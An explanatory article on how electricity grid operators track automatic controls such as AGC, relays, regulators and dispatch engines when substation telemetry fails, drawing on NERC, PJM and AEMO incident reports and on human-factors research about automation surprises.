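# How grid operators keep track of automation when substation telemetry fails

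## What does a control room see, and what is lost when substation telemetry fails?

Operators run a high-voltage electricity grid from control rooms that can be hundreds of kilometres from the equipment. They monitor it through telemetry, the measurements and switch positions that substations send automatically. Substations are where lines meet, and they contain transformers that change the voltage and circuit breakers that connect or disconnect lines. Much of the equipment acts without an operator's command. Protective relays open a breaker when they detect a fault, and voltage regulators adjust the transformers. In the control centre, automatic generation control (AGC) changes the output of power plants every few seconds. When telemetry fails, much of this automation can keep acting, but operators can no longer see the state of the grid or what the automation is doing to it.

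The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the continent's grid, described one such failure in its August 2018 case report, *Loss of Substation Data Circuits to SCADA*. A North American transmission company had moved its substation data to an alternate control centre during a day of firewall upgrades. Late that evening, it told its telecommunications provider to move the data circuits back. The provider disconnected them from the alternate centre, but its own network failed before it could connect them to the primary one. The operators could no longer see data from most of the company's substations.

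The operators notified their reliability coordinator (the organisation that watches over the wider region), sent staff to the key substations, and monitored the lines to neighbouring grids using data the neighbours sent. The data circuits came back about eight hours after the failure. Relays and regulators in the substations keep working when a data circuit fails. If a breaker had tripped during those hours, the operators would have had to infer it from a neighbour's readings or from the substations they could still see, or hear about it from a technician on site.

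### From the sensor to the screen

Instrument transformers in a substation scale each line's voltage and current down to levels that electronics can handle, and a meter or relay uses them to compute the line's power. The remote terminal unit (RTU), a microprocessor device in the substation, collects the power readings, breaker positions and local alarms and sends them to the control room over fibre, microwave or a leased circuit. The RTU also receives the control room's commands to open or close breakers, so if it fails, operators can no longer monitor or control the substation remotely.

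A front-end processor at the control centre receives the messages and checks them for transmission errors. The supervisory control and data acquisition system (SCADA) stores the 180 MW, shows it on the operators' diagram of the grid, and compares it with the line's limit. If the flow comes too close to the limit, the system adds an entry to the alarm list and plays a sound. Readings from neighbouring companies arrive over a separate link between control centres, which uses the Inter-Control Center Communications Protocol (ICCP).

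SCADA passes the number to the other programs of the energy management system (EMS), the software operators use to assess the grid's state and regulate generation. The reference document on EMS failures in NERC's *RSTC Agenda September 11 2024* (2024) maps which program depends on which. AGC takes in the grid's frequency, the flows on lines to neighbouring areas and the output of each generator, and returns new output targets through SCADA. The state estimator uses breaker positions, transformer settings, flows and voltages to calculate the voltage at every node of the network, including nodes without a meter. Contingency analysis starts from the estimator's solution, simulates the loss of one line or generator after another, and warns the operators which loss would cause trouble. Without SCADA's data, neither AGC nor the estimator can work properly, and contingency analysis needs a valid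 solution from the estimator.

The estimator also does some checking of its own. In the standard method it finds the set of voltages *x* that minimises

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is the reading of meter *i*, hᵢ(x) is the reading that meter ought to give if the voltages were *x*, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. A reading that lies far from its hᵢ(x) stands out, and the software can discard it. This works well against a single faulty meter. It is weaker when a whole substation freezes at once, because the frozen readings still agree with one another. The disagreement then appears only on the lines to neighbouring stations, and only after the real flows have moved.

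### Why a dead link can look like a steady value

Each value travels with a few flag bits that describe its quality. In DNP3, the usual protocol between RTUs and SCADA in North America, these flags show whether a point is online, whether the RTU has lost contact with the device that measures it, and whether someone has forced the value by hand. The European counterpart, IEC 60870-5-104, has flags for "invalid", "substituted" and "not topical", which means that the latest update failed or is overdue. SCADA also sets its own flag when an RTU stops responding. These flags reveal a fault only if some device detects it. If a program inside the RTU hangs while its communication port keeps working, SCADA can keep receiving the old value flagged as good.

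Reporting only on change makes a telemetry failure harder to notice. To save capacity, many RTUs send a reading only when it has moved by more than a set margin, the deadband, since the last report. With a deadband of 2 MW, the flow on the line can vary between 179 and 181 MW for ten minutes without producing a message, while the screen shows 180, which is close enough. If a digger cuts the fibre in the first of those minutes, the control room still receives no messages and the screen still shows 180.

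Engineers tell the two cases apart with full scans, in which SCADA requests every value whether or not it has changed, and with heartbeats, regular signals whose absence shows that a link or program has failed. Under the default timers of IEC 60870-5-104, a test message goes out after 20 seconds without traffic, and the connection counts as failed if no reply arrives within another 15. A clean cut should therefore be detected in about 35 seconds. NERC's *Control Network Communication Path* (2015) describes a case in which a system operator reported that the SCADA heartbeat had flat-lined while technicians were making a change to a server. Other traffic had saturated a network link that SCADA needed. The technicians stopped work and switched SCADA back to the primary data centre.

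But a heartbeat tests only the path it travels. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* includes a case from 2023 in which one of a pair of redundant network switches "half failed". The firewalls behind it did not fully change over to the healthy side, data from other control centres dropped in and out, and the company lost its monitoring for more than 30 minutes. The remedy was a health check that continuously confirms that the firewall can reach devices *beyond* the switch it is plugged into, according to slides on the case from PJM (2023), which operates the largest grid in the United States.

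A similar gap turned up two years later. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025) summarises three communication failures between control centres. In one, a leased line had degraded until it carried traffic in only one direction, and the servers appeared healthy but were transmitting no data. A stronger heartbeat for such a case is a counter that the RTU increments every few seconds and SCADA checks for changes, because the counter has to travel the same path as the measurements.

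### Missing, frozen, and late or partial data

For the person at the desk, what matters most is how the loss appears on the screen.

Sometimes missing data is marked as missing. SCADA greys out the 180 MW or puts a letter beside it, and an alarm reports that the RTU has failed. The operator can notice this at once and knows which numbers to distrust. But a single cut fibre may leave hundreds of points marked as missing and fill the alarm list with them. The alarms also have to be configured properly. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) describes several failures at Canadian reliability coordinators that lasted longer partly because badly configured alarms made operators slower to notice them.

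Data can also be frozen but shown as current. If the line trips after the data freezes, the true flow is zero but the screen still shows 180 MW in the usual colour, with no alarm. A live measurement usually flickers in its last digit, so a perfectly flat trend is suspicious, though less so where the RTU reports only on change. The far end of the line has its own RTU, so the operator may see 180 MW at one end and zero at the other, which cannot both be right. A command may produce no visible effect, or a neighbour may telephone. The operator has to look for most of these clues, and the software downstream may not help. In a 2022 case in NERC's guide, a fault after a model update allowed a state estimator to keep solving with power-flow data that had stopped updating. Operators normally take a solved estimator as a sign of health.

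Late or partial data fall somewhere between. Some values on the screen are seconds old and others are minutes old, or half the substations update while the rest drop in and out, as in the half-failed switch of 2023. Each value may have been correct when it was measured, but together the values don't match the state of the grid at any one time. Operators notice the problem fairly soon because quality flags flicker and readings from the two ends of a line disagree. They take longer to work out which readings to believe, and time stamps help only if the display shows them.

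Software often keeps the last good value on purpose when no new one arrives, so that a brief dropout does not upset a calculation. This is marked missing data if the display shows the operator that the value is old. Otherwise it is a frozen value, even though the software kept it deliberately.

### What operators need to know

When telemetry fails, operators can lose what researchers call situation awareness. The standard definition comes from Mica Endsley, an American human-factors engineer, who in 1995 divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

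On the grid, an operator perceives that a breaker has opened and that the flow on its line has dropped from 180 MW to zero. The operator understands that the power has shifted to a parallel line, which now runs close to its limit. The operator then projects that rising evening demand will push the parallel line over that limit within the hour unless someone reduces generation behind it first.

The levels correspond roughly to the parts of the EMS. When an RTU fails, operators lose perception at one station. Without the state estimator, they lose values that no meter supplies and find the state of the whole system harder to interpret. Without contingency analysis, they must project by hand or from earlier studies. Frozen data are worse in one respect, because perception seems intact and the operator interprets and projects from the old values with full confidence.

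Operators must also keep track of what automation does. If AGC has raised a power plant's output or a regulator has shifted a transformer during the telemetry outage, the operator needs to know that it happened, why, and whether more changes will follow. An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect.

### How often it happens, and for how long

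NERC's 2024 reference document gives the fullest recent count. NERC's working group analysed 263 EMS failures, each lasting at least 30 minutes, that 132 organisations reported for 2019 to 2023. "Maintenance" here covers upgrades, patches and faulty settings, and "facility" covers problems such as loss of power to a building.

| Function lost | Events | Software | Communications | Maintenance | Facility |
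|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All monitoring or control | 140 | 31 | 49 | 39 | 21 |
| State estimator or contingency analysis | 89 | 49 | 10 | 27 | 3 |
| RTUs | 25 | 2 | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| Links between control centres (ICCP) | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| AGC | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 263 | 83 | 75 | 73 | 32 |

The average outage lasted about 73 minutes, from which NERC calculated that the systems were available 99.99% of the time. It found no case in which an outage led to the loss of a generator, a transmission line or any customer's supply, so these outages seldom do harm on their own. They are dangerous when they coincide with a disturbance, because operators then have to make decisions about equipment whose condition they cannot see.

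The 25 RTU failures are a minimum, because some failures don't have to be reported. Since April 2019, the mandatory standard in the United States and some Canadian provinces has required a report only when a control centre loses *all* monitoring or control for 30 minutes. Reports of partial losses, such as the loss of data from a few substations, are voluntary, and NERC attributes part of the decline in these reports to the 2019 change. The voluntary scheme's definition, which ERCOT (2026), the Texas grid operator, reproduces in its current manual, gives loss of communications from an RTU as an example of a reportable event, but the 30-minute threshold still applies. Frozen data are probably the most under-counted, because operators can't report failures they don't notice.

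The length of these failures has been fairly steady. In NERC's earlier analysis of 220 failures, the median was 60 minutes in 2018 and 2019 and 62.5 minutes in 2020. In 2020, transmission companies took a median of 58 minutes to recover from a loss of SCADA and 73 minutes from a loss of the estimator or contingency analysis. The eight-hour outage in the 2018 report was long by comparison, though not the longest on record.

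### What causes the failures

A longer outage appears among the 2023 cases in NERC's guide. A transmission company had fibre and microwave links to several remote substations. It had taken the microwave link out of service for planned work and moved those circuits to the fibre. The fibre then failed, and the company could not monitor or control the substations for 11 hours and 30 minutes.

Several of these failures happened during planned work. The 2018 outage occurred during a scheduled transfer and the 2015 one during a server change. In the first of the three failures between control centres that PJM described in 2025, maintenance on a backup power supply knocked out a firewall. The encrypted tunnel between the centres stayed active, but a fault in matching network addresses to machines blocked the data inside it. The second failure had no known trigger. The tunnel failed, and two communication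 servers that could no longer reach each other both became primary. Their databases no longer matched, and the company had to restart its EMS from cold.

NERC's newer lessons cover similar failures. The Control Global trade-press column *Why won’t NERC identify control system incidents as being cyber-related?* names NERC's other 2025 lesson, in which a GPS clock failed and SCADA and EMS monitoring was lost. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced two more in June 2026, one on a SCADA failover and the other on a loss of telecommunications caused by a lack of oversight of a contractor.

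Backup equipment, then, protects least while someone is working on it or switching over to it. Operators usually know when such work is under way, so they can be wary of an unusually quiet screen. In NERC's report, the company in the 2018 case recommended moving data circuits only in the daytime on business days, when technicians are already at work, and in blocks, so that a failed transfer cuts off data from one block of substations instead of most of them.

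Power supply is the other weak point at the substation and accounts for some of the facility failures in the table. NERC's *Loss of Station Observability* advises companies to run RTUs and their communication equipment from the station battery. Equipment on the ordinary alternating-current supply can shut down in a local power failure, when operators most want to see the station.

The data link may also carry signals between protective relays, so its failure can cut off the control room's telemetry and change how the substation's automation behaves at the same time. Relays at the two ends of a line exchange signals to locate faults and clear them quickly, and they often share fibre and multiplexers with the RTU. The fibre break of 2023 affected some relay communications too. NERC's *Protracted Fault in a Transmission Substation* (2020) describes a station where all eight power supplies in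 the communication equipment had shut down automatically. When a fault occurred, the relays could not exchange signals, and the fault lasted longer than the normal clearing time. If even one of the power supplies had stayed on, the relays would have cleared the fault at normal speed.

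## What does the automation do when its data stop?

A transformer's voltage regulator can work normally through an eight-hour telemetry failure because it reads the voltage of its own transformer, but AGC can't because it needs readings from power plants and border lines all over its area. Where a device gets its data mostly determines what it does during a telemetry failure and how much an operator can infer about it without seeing it.

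Engineers decide in advance how each device responds when it loses an input. The device can continue with its remaining data, hold its last output, calculate with the last good value, substitute an estimate from a model, or move to a preset safe state such as zero power. When a controller holds its output, the operator knows roughly where it has left the equipment. But a controller that keeps calculating from old or estimated values also keeps moving equipment, and the operator must know which values it is using to predict where the equipment will end up.

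### Devices that take their own measurements

Protective relays, voltage regulators and the governors that control generators' power all take their measurements on site. *Widespread Loss of Communications in Grid Systems* (Guttromson, Donnelly and Trudnowski, 2018) examines the extreme case of a grid that loses every communication link, and assumes that such local controls stay in service throughout.

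Relays that compare the current at both ends of a line normally stop doing so when the link between them fails, and switch to slower protection that needs only local readings. An operator who has lost telemetry from a station can therefore assume that its relays will still clear a fault, perhaps more slowly, but can't tell whether they have already done so.

A voltage regulator typically waits until the voltage has been outside a set band for about half a minute, adjusts the transformer by one step of less than 1%, and waits again. The operator can reasonably assume that customers' voltage is near its target, but cannot tell how many steps the regulator has left. This matters most on a stressed grid, because the regulator holds up customers' voltage, and with it their demand, while the voltage on the high side of the transformer falls. Guttromson and colleagues link the spread of these transformers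 to voltage stability problems for this reason.

Governors respond to frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. The response is proportional:

ΔP = −(P_rated / R) × (Δf / f₀)

Here P_rated is the generator's full output, f₀ is the normal frequency, Δf is the deviation from it, and R is a setting called the droop, commonly 5%. If the frequency of a 50 Hz grid falls by 0.1 Hz, or 0.2%, a 500 MW generator with 5% droop adds 4% of its rating, which is 20 MW. Governors can do this without sending a message outside the power station. They stop a fall in frequency, but AGC has to bring it back to normal.

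AEMO (2021), the operator of the grid and electricity market in eastern and southern Australia, describes a rule requiring generators to be able to respond in this way within 10 seconds. By January 2021, about 29.1 GW of capacity had fully or partly adopted the settings or already met them. If governors can't stop the fall in frequency, relays in the substations, which also measure frequency on site, disconnect customers. In North America this typically starts at 59.1 Hz and continues down to 58.3 Hz, and can cut off up to a quarter of demand.

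Governors are the easiest local devices to reason about from a distance. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so a control room can measure it at its own power supply. An operator who sees 49.9 Hz knows that governors across the grid have raised output, and roughly by how much.

But frequency does not show which lines are carrying the extra power. Guttromson and colleagues tested this on a simplified model of the grid in western North America, assuming that plant staff had no voice or data links and adjusted output by frequency alone, as they would under an emergency guide for the region. They drew 1,000 random combinations of plant output, keeping each plant within 15% of its usual level at peak demand and total supply equal to demand. In about 13% of cases the model found no solution, which they took as a sign of strained voltages but not necessarily of collapse.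 In some of the others, so much power flowed between Oregon and California that relays would probably have tripped the lines. The researchers wanted to bound the worst case, and a loss of every link is very unlikely. Still, staff could not have used frequency to tell the safe combinations from the dangerous ones, because supply matched demand in all of them.

### Automatic generation control

AGC is supposed to make each area correct its own imbalance and leave its neighbours' alone. Frequency can't show which area is at fault, so AGC also uses the power flowing across the area's borders. The *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2019), an agreement among the grid operators of continental Europe, combines the two in the area control error (ACE):

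ACE = (P_actual − P_scheduled) + K × (f − f_set)

P_actual is the area's measured net exports, P_scheduled is what it has agreed to export, and f_set is the target frequency, normally 50 Hz. K, in megawatts per hertz, is an estimate of how much the area's power changes on its own when frequency changes, mainly through governors. North American operators use the same idea with different signs and units.

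Suppose a power plant fails and leaves an area 600 MW short. Frequency drops by 0.02 Hz, and K is 5,000 MW/Hz. The area's governors and loads make up 5,000 × 0.02 = 100 MW of the shortage. Neighbouring areas make up the other 500 MW, so the area's exports fall 500 MW below schedule. AGC computes −500 + 5,000 × (−0.02) = −600 MW, which matches the shortage.

Now suppose the export reading froze just before the plant failed, when exports were on schedule. AGC computes 0 − 100 = −100 MW. The operator sees a modest error like those that come and go all day.

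A frozen reading also doesn't reflect the controller's own corrections. The European policy requires a proportional-integral controller, which responds to both the present error and the error it has accumulated. The controller recalculates every 1 to 5 seconds, and its integral time constant is typically 50 to 200 seconds. With a time constant of 100 seconds and no proportional part, the controller would start by raising output at 6 MW per second with live data, but at only 1 MW per second with the frozen reading. As the plants add power, true exports rise back towards schedule, but only the frequency term reflects the improvement. If the plants responded instantly and nothing else changed, the controller would take ten minutes to make up almost two-thirds of the shortage, compared with 100 seconds with live data.

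The result is worse if the reading freezes after the plant has failed, at 500 MW below schedule. AGC responds correctly at first and raises output by 600 MW, which ends the shortage. But the frozen reading still contributes −500 MW to the computed error, so AGC keeps raising output. In practice AGC would run out of reserve before the computed error reached zero, which would happen only when frequency was 0.1 Hz too high and the area had a surplus of 3,000 MW.

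| Situation | Export term (MW) | Frequency term (MW) | Computed ACE (MW) | True ACE (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage, live reading | −500 | −100 | −600 | −600 |
| Shortage, reading frozen on schedule | 0 | −100 | −100 | −600 |
| Shortage corrected, reading frozen 500 MW below schedule | −500 | 0 | −500 | 0 |

NERC's *White Paper on the Calculation of Reporting ACE* (2015) notes that an AGC system may in practice use several versions of ACE, some smoothed and some with extra terms for changes the operator expects. The ACE on the operator's screen may therefore differ from the one that controls the plants.

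To alert operators to bad inputs, the North American standard *BAL-005-1* requires that they receive quality flags for missing or invalid data used to calculate ACE, and the European policy requires an alarm. Neither measure detects a frozen value that is still flagged as good, and frozen border readings contributed to a Europe-wide frequency deviation in January 2019.

Europe's coordination centres also check that the border flows reported by all areas add up to zero. In the example above, the sum would be wrong by 500 MW. The check would miss a frozen meter on a border line if both operators relied on it, and they must use the same primary measurement in their controllers. Both would receive the same wrong number with opposite signs, so the sum would still be zero. The *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* requires a backup measurement on any border line that can carry more than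 50 MW, and comparing it with the primary measurement would expose the fault. For virtual tie-lines, which are exchanges of power that exist only as numbers in the two areas' controllers, the policy requires an automatic plausibility check for faults such as frozen values. One method is to send a saw-tooth signal, which rises and resets continuously, so a flat stretch shows that the link has failed.

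When the operator knows that data are missing, AGC can run on the rest. The policy requires a mode that uses only frequency and another that uses only border flows. In a third, which it calls "Frozen Control Mode", the controller still calculates ACE but holds its output constant. In manual mode, the operator types in either the missing inputs or the output. In the example, the frequency-only mode would give −100 MW, the same as when the reading froze at its scheduled value. But an operator who has selected that mode knows that AGC is ignoring border flows and can telephone the neighbours for them.

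When AGC returns to normal operation, its integral part may still hold error accumulated before or during the outage. AGC can then start by correcting an imbalance that no longer exists, so the policy recommends considering resetting the integral part before switching back.

Operators can also telephone the plants and tell them to hold their output. NERC's *Loss of Automatic Generation Control During Routine Update* (2020) describes a failure in December 2019 in which a software update lengthened an alarm message to 81 characters, one more than the program could store. AGC failed at one control centre, and when the dispatcher switched to the other, which had the same update, it failed there too. ACE was no longer calculated automatically, so the dispatcher called the plants under AGC and told them to stay at their current output. The operator then knows each plant's output, apart from small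 changes made by its governor. But demand keeps changing, and the area's imbalance grows until the dispatcher calls again. In Texas, ERCOT can instead put one of the companies that control generators on constant frequency control, so that the company's controller regulates the whole grid's frequency.

AGC can also suspend itself and stay suspended until someone resets it by hand. In January 2020, a brief power failure at one of AEMO's two control rooms suspended AGC there. About four hours later, AEMO made that control room the active one, and the next set of dispatch instructions contained no frequency regulation for the mainland. Staff switched back within about five minutes and later installed alarms for such power failures.

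### The dispatch engine

Every five minutes the dispatch engine calculates the cheapest set of generator outputs that meets demand without overloading a line. It has to start from what each generator is producing now, because a generator can change its output only so much in five minutes. When SCADA data stop, AEMO's engine keeps running, and it and the forecasting programs that feed it fill the gaps by fixed rules.

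| Missing input | Substitute |
|---|---|
| Current output of generators that the engine dispatches, including large wind and solar farms | The target from the previous five minutes |
| "Unscheduled data", broadly readings from equipment that the engine does not dispatch | The last good value, for up to 72 hours |
| Line ratings that arrive by telemetry | The last good value |
| Five-minute demand forecast | An estimate from past demand and the previous interval's supply in the region |
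| AEMO's wind and solar forecasts | A forecast from weather predictions alone |
| Forecasts taken directly from the EMS for a few renewable sites | The last target received |

Wind and solar farms that send in their own forecasts carry on as usual.

When the engine uses the previous target as its starting point, it feeds its own output into the next calculation. If a generator is stuck at 300 MW after receiving a target of 320 MW, the next calculation starts from 300 MW with telemetry but from 320 MW without it. Without telemetry, the engine may then set a target of 340 MW, which is 40 MW more than the generator is producing. The operator can still read the targets, but they show only what the generators should be doing. Governors widen the gap because they move generators away from their targets whenever frequency deviates. During AEMO's SCADA outage of January 2021, the combined shift reached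 about 1,157 MW.

The 72-hour rule allows a reading to stay in use for three days, but most EMS outages last about an hour, so the long limit matters mainly for a single failed point that no one repairs. How quickly a reading goes out of date depends on what it measures. A line can carry more power in cool or windy weather, so a rating from a hot afternoon will restrict generators unnecessarily in the evening, and a rating from a cool morning may allow an overload by noon. AEMO attributes a price spike in the 2021 outage largely to limits based on old ratings for a Queensland line.

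Estimates from a model become inaccurate more gradually. AEMO's longer-range forecasting system replaces missing meter readings with the generators' dispatch targets, because supply must roughly equal demand. AEMO considers the results reasonably accurate for a limited period, but the method is circular because the targets depend on a demand forecast.

In an earlier case, on 28 January 2020, suspect data from one solar farm corrupted the demand figure for New South Wales, and the engine switched to its backup estimate. The gap between the generation it dispatched and actual demand kept growing. Operators noticed suspect forecasts at 17:15, but their first attempts to fix the problem failed, and it lasted until they moved the EMS to the other control centre at 18:30. Frequency stayed above 50.15 Hz for around 28 minutes, outside the Australian standard. Nearly all of the telemetry was working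 and operators could see the frequency, but they couldn't easily correct the number the engine was using to dispatch generation.

ERCOT gives its operators more of this work. If ERCOT's engine produces no valid solution, operators can issue emergency base points, output targets that they raise or lower to control frequency, and warn the market by a hotline call. If a spike in telemetry distorts the short-term demand forecast, they switch to a second short-term forecast and, if that is distorted too, to a medium-term one. Because operators choose these substitutes themselves, they know which one is in use. Afterwards they have to check that good data have replaced the spike in the stored history, or future forecasts will be wrong too.

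### Schemes that need both ends of a link

A remedial action scheme detects a particular event in one part of the grid and takes a prearranged action in another within a fraction of a second. Substations send measurements to a central controller, which sends commands to other substations or power plants. Western North America has more than a hundred of these schemes, which let lines carry more power than would otherwise be safe.

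One scheme protects the lines between Oregon and California. In a simulation by Guttromson and colleagues, Arizona suddenly lost 1,400 MW of generation, which drew more power south over those lines. When the scheme was working, it tripped 1,000 MW of generation on the Columbia River and prevented excessive flow.

The scheme has duplicate communication channels, so one failed link does not disable it. If all the channels fail, the scheme does nothing, and the lines can safely carry less power even though the grid looks the same as before. An operator who knows that the scheme is out can infer that the transfer limit is now too high. In this example, operators would reduce the flow by 300 to 400 MW, raising generation in southern California and lowering it in the Pacific Northwest. They would need to talk to people in both regions, but the same failure may have cut off the telephones.

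A failure in one direction is harder to interpret. If measurements reach the controller but its commands don't reach the power plant, the controller's log will show a trip command while the plant keeps running. The operator has to look for the command's effect, such as a drop in the line's flow.

Other equipment moves to a preset safe state when its link fails. Murraylink, a direct-current line between Victoria and South Australia, reduced its flow from 185 MW to zero when its control scheme failed during a 2021 SCADA outage. AEMO expects this response, and an operator who knows the rule can infer the flow without a reading. But the grid then has to absorb a sudden change while operators can see less of it than usual.

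### Switches on local feeders

Feeders are the medium-voltage lines that carry power from a substation through a town or rural district. Many companies have fitted them with switches that isolate a damaged stretch and restore supply to the rest. A control-centre program that runs this process normally blocks itself if readings from the switches are missing. Switches that coordinate by messaging one another usually disable automatic restoration when the messages stop. In both cases, the feeder stays as the relays left it until a person intervenes.

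Other switches need no messages and use only voltage measurements and timers. Suppose feeders A and B meet at a switch that is normally open, and a tree falls on A close to its substation. The substation breaker trips, recloses without success and locks open. A switch halfway along A measures no voltage and opens after a set delay, which isolates the damaged half. After a longer delay, the switch between the feeders closes, and B supplies the undamaged half of A. Customers there have their power back within a minute or so.

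If the reports from these switches can't reach the control room, the operator's diagram still shows the old arrangement. The operator may be able to infer the change from a jump in B's load at its substation, if that reading still works, and from outage reports that come from customers near the fallen tree but not from those further along A. An operator who misses these signs may overload B by transferring more customers to it. Repair crews are also in danger, because the far half of A is live even though its own substation breaker is open. Crews therefore test a line for voltage and earth it before they touch it, whatever the diagram shows.

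Voltage regulators and capacitor banks along a feeder often take their settings from a central program. Many return to local settings after the program's signal has been missing for a fixed period. An operator who knows the length of that period can work out when the change happened. When the link comes back, the central program may adjust all of them again at once.

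## Why does automation surprise people who know it well?

Automation can surprise operators who know its rules because they must also notice when a rule takes effect, and they get little practice at this when the automation is reliable. An operator can know that AGC suspends itself after a power failure, that the dispatch engine falls back on its previous target, and that a voltage regulator waits about half a minute before each step, and still be surprised when any of these happens.

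Psychologists and engineers have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly in process plants, airliner cockpits and nuclear control rooms. Much of their theory applies to grid control, where a few people also supervise automatic controllers through screens. Their measurements are a less reliable guide because the tasks and the people differ.

### The work that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, but quoted Bibby and colleagues, who named electric power networks as highly automated systems that still need people. Bainbridge argued that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator has to check that the automation is working and take over when it isn't.

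Taking over from automation requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting in one direction and then the other. Bainbridge pointed out that an expert who has only monitored for a long time may have become a beginner again, and will have to take over just when something is wrong and the process needs unusual handling. A dispatcher who loses AGC for long has to balance the area by telephone, where it is easy to overshoot because each instruction takes a while to show any effect.

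People also forget knowledge they rarely use, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice with feedback. Control rooms get little practice with EMS failures, since NERC's count works out at about one per organisation every two and a half years. If five crews share the shifts, each crew would meet one about every twelve years. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because operators rarely have to step in.

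Operators also keep a mental picture of the present situation, made up less of raw readings than of predictions and decisions they have already drawn from them, such as which line will reach its limit first this evening. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been supervising the automation has a less detailed picture, but still has to act on it in an emergency.

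When telemetry fails, operators' picture of the grid also goes out of date. An operator who was on duty when the data stopped can at least reason forward from the last known state, but a colleague who takes over four hours into an eight-hour outage has to piece together the current state from handover notes, telephone calls and old values on a screen.

People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited laboratory vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, and someone has to notice when those fail, as badly configured alarms did at several Canadian reliability coordinators.

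A controller that calculates better than its supervisor is even harder to check. No operator can redo a dispatch engine's calculation by hand in the five minutes before the next one. Bainbridge concluded that the operator can judge only whether the computer's decisions look acceptable. They can look acceptable for quite a while even when they are based on stale data.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), which returns to Bainbridge's argument, repeats the objection to solving these problems by giving the monitoring to less skilled staff and keeping experts for emergencies. Unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at or what to look for.

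### How a surprise forms

Bainbridge explains why operators are ill prepared when automation fails, but says less about automation that works as designed and still surprises them. The main source on those cases is research on airline pilots in the 1990s. Sarter, Woods and Billings described automation surprises in 1997. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) uses simulator studies, pilot surveys and incident reports to describe how these surprises develop.

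The pilots in these studies wanted to know what the autopilot was doing, why, and how they had got into the current mode. Woods and Sarter found that surprise was most likely when the automation acted without having just been instructed to, the crew didn't fully understand it, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next. Their account closely fits AEMO's case of January 2020, when staff switched to a control room where a power failure had suspended AGC about four hours earlier.

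The surprise begins with a change that nobody notices. Automation may act on an input its operator hasn't seen, or it may change mode, which means it starts to respond differently to the same inputs. Some mode changes follow a command, while others are indirect, meaning the system switches on its own when it detects a certain condition. The suspension at AEMO was indirect, since no operator had ordered it.

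A telemetry failure can cause several indirect mode changes within minutes, as relays, the dispatch engine and the voltage regulators on feeders switch to the rules they follow when they lose their usual data or signals. Operators see little of these modes on an ordinary day.

Operators who lose track of which mode a device is in can make a mode error, an action that would be right if the device were in a different mode. Suppose a dispatcher believes that automatic generation control (AGC) is suspended and telephones a power plant for another 50 MW. If AGC is running, it detects the surplus and lowers other plants by about 50 MW. The call then seems to have had no effect, and the dispatcher may well ask for more. Woods and Sarter don't count this as a purely human error, because it requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds to the same input differently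 in different modes.

The display often shows the mode somewhere. In the cockpits that Woods and Sarter studied, small indications on the main flight display announced mode changes, and one pilot complained that you could miss a change unless you stared at it. Woods and Sarter distinguish available data from observability, which depends on how much mental work it takes to understand the data. At AEMO, the suspended AGC was in the control room that was not in charge at the time, and no alarm drew attention to the suspension.

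When telemetry fails, operators have even less data about what the automation is doing. Automatic generation control runs in the control centre, so the operator can still look up its mode. But the operator can't see a regulator's position or whether a relay has switched to slower protection, because that information travels over the link that failed.

Effective automation can also hide trouble while every reading is correct. Bainbridge warned that a controller can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it, so that no trend appears until the controller can no longer compensate. She advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. Woods and Sarter give the example of an aircraft with more lift on one wing than the other because of ice or engine trouble. The autopilot compensates silently until it nears the limit of what it can correct, and the crew then takes over late, when the aircraft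 is already hard to control. Voltage regulators can similarly hide trouble on a stressed grid by holding up customers' voltage. Without telemetry to show how many steps the regulators have left, the operator may not see a sign of trouble until they have used them all.

In normal work, operators check their beliefs about the system each time they look at the screen. A frozen reading looks the same whether those beliefs are true or false, but an operator who doesn't know it is frozen keeps gaining confidence from it. At AEMO, nothing depended on the suspended AGC until the switch, so the assumption that it was ready for use went untested.

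The mismatch finally shows up in how the equipment behaves. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally noticed it when the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started its descent, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the mode display. Noticing this late may leave too little time to recover. AEMO found out only from the dispatch instructions that followed the switch, but it could go back to a working control room.

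A pilot can often see or feel what the aircraft is doing, but a grid operator observes the grid's behaviour almost entirely through telemetry. When telemetry fails, the late warning that this behaviour provides also becomes weaker. The operator is left mostly with the grid's frequency, neighbours' data and telephone calls. Some surprises will come only when the data return and the operator sees the combined result of what the relays, the regulators and AGC did in the meantime. There may be no record of the order in which they acted.

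### Why experience only partly protects

Woods and Sarter credited pilots' skill with keeping most of these breakdowns harmless. Crews learned which features to distrust, invented workarounds, and restricted the automation they used in difficult situations. But people mainly gain experience with the modes they use. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that the systems took more time to learn than the airlines allowed, and that pilots learned a set of basic modes in training and picked up the rest on the job. A grid operator who learns on the job will encounter the modes that apply during a telemetry failure last, if at all. Long experience with normal operation may even make the operator more certain of an expectation that no longer holds.

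People also have more to monitor, interpret and communicate the further a situation departs from normal, which Woods and Sarter call the escalation principle. An awkward interface therefore takes the most attention when its users are busiest. The operators in NERC's 2018 case would have had to work out the modes of equipment they couldn't see while also arranging site visits and watching the border lines through neighbours' data.

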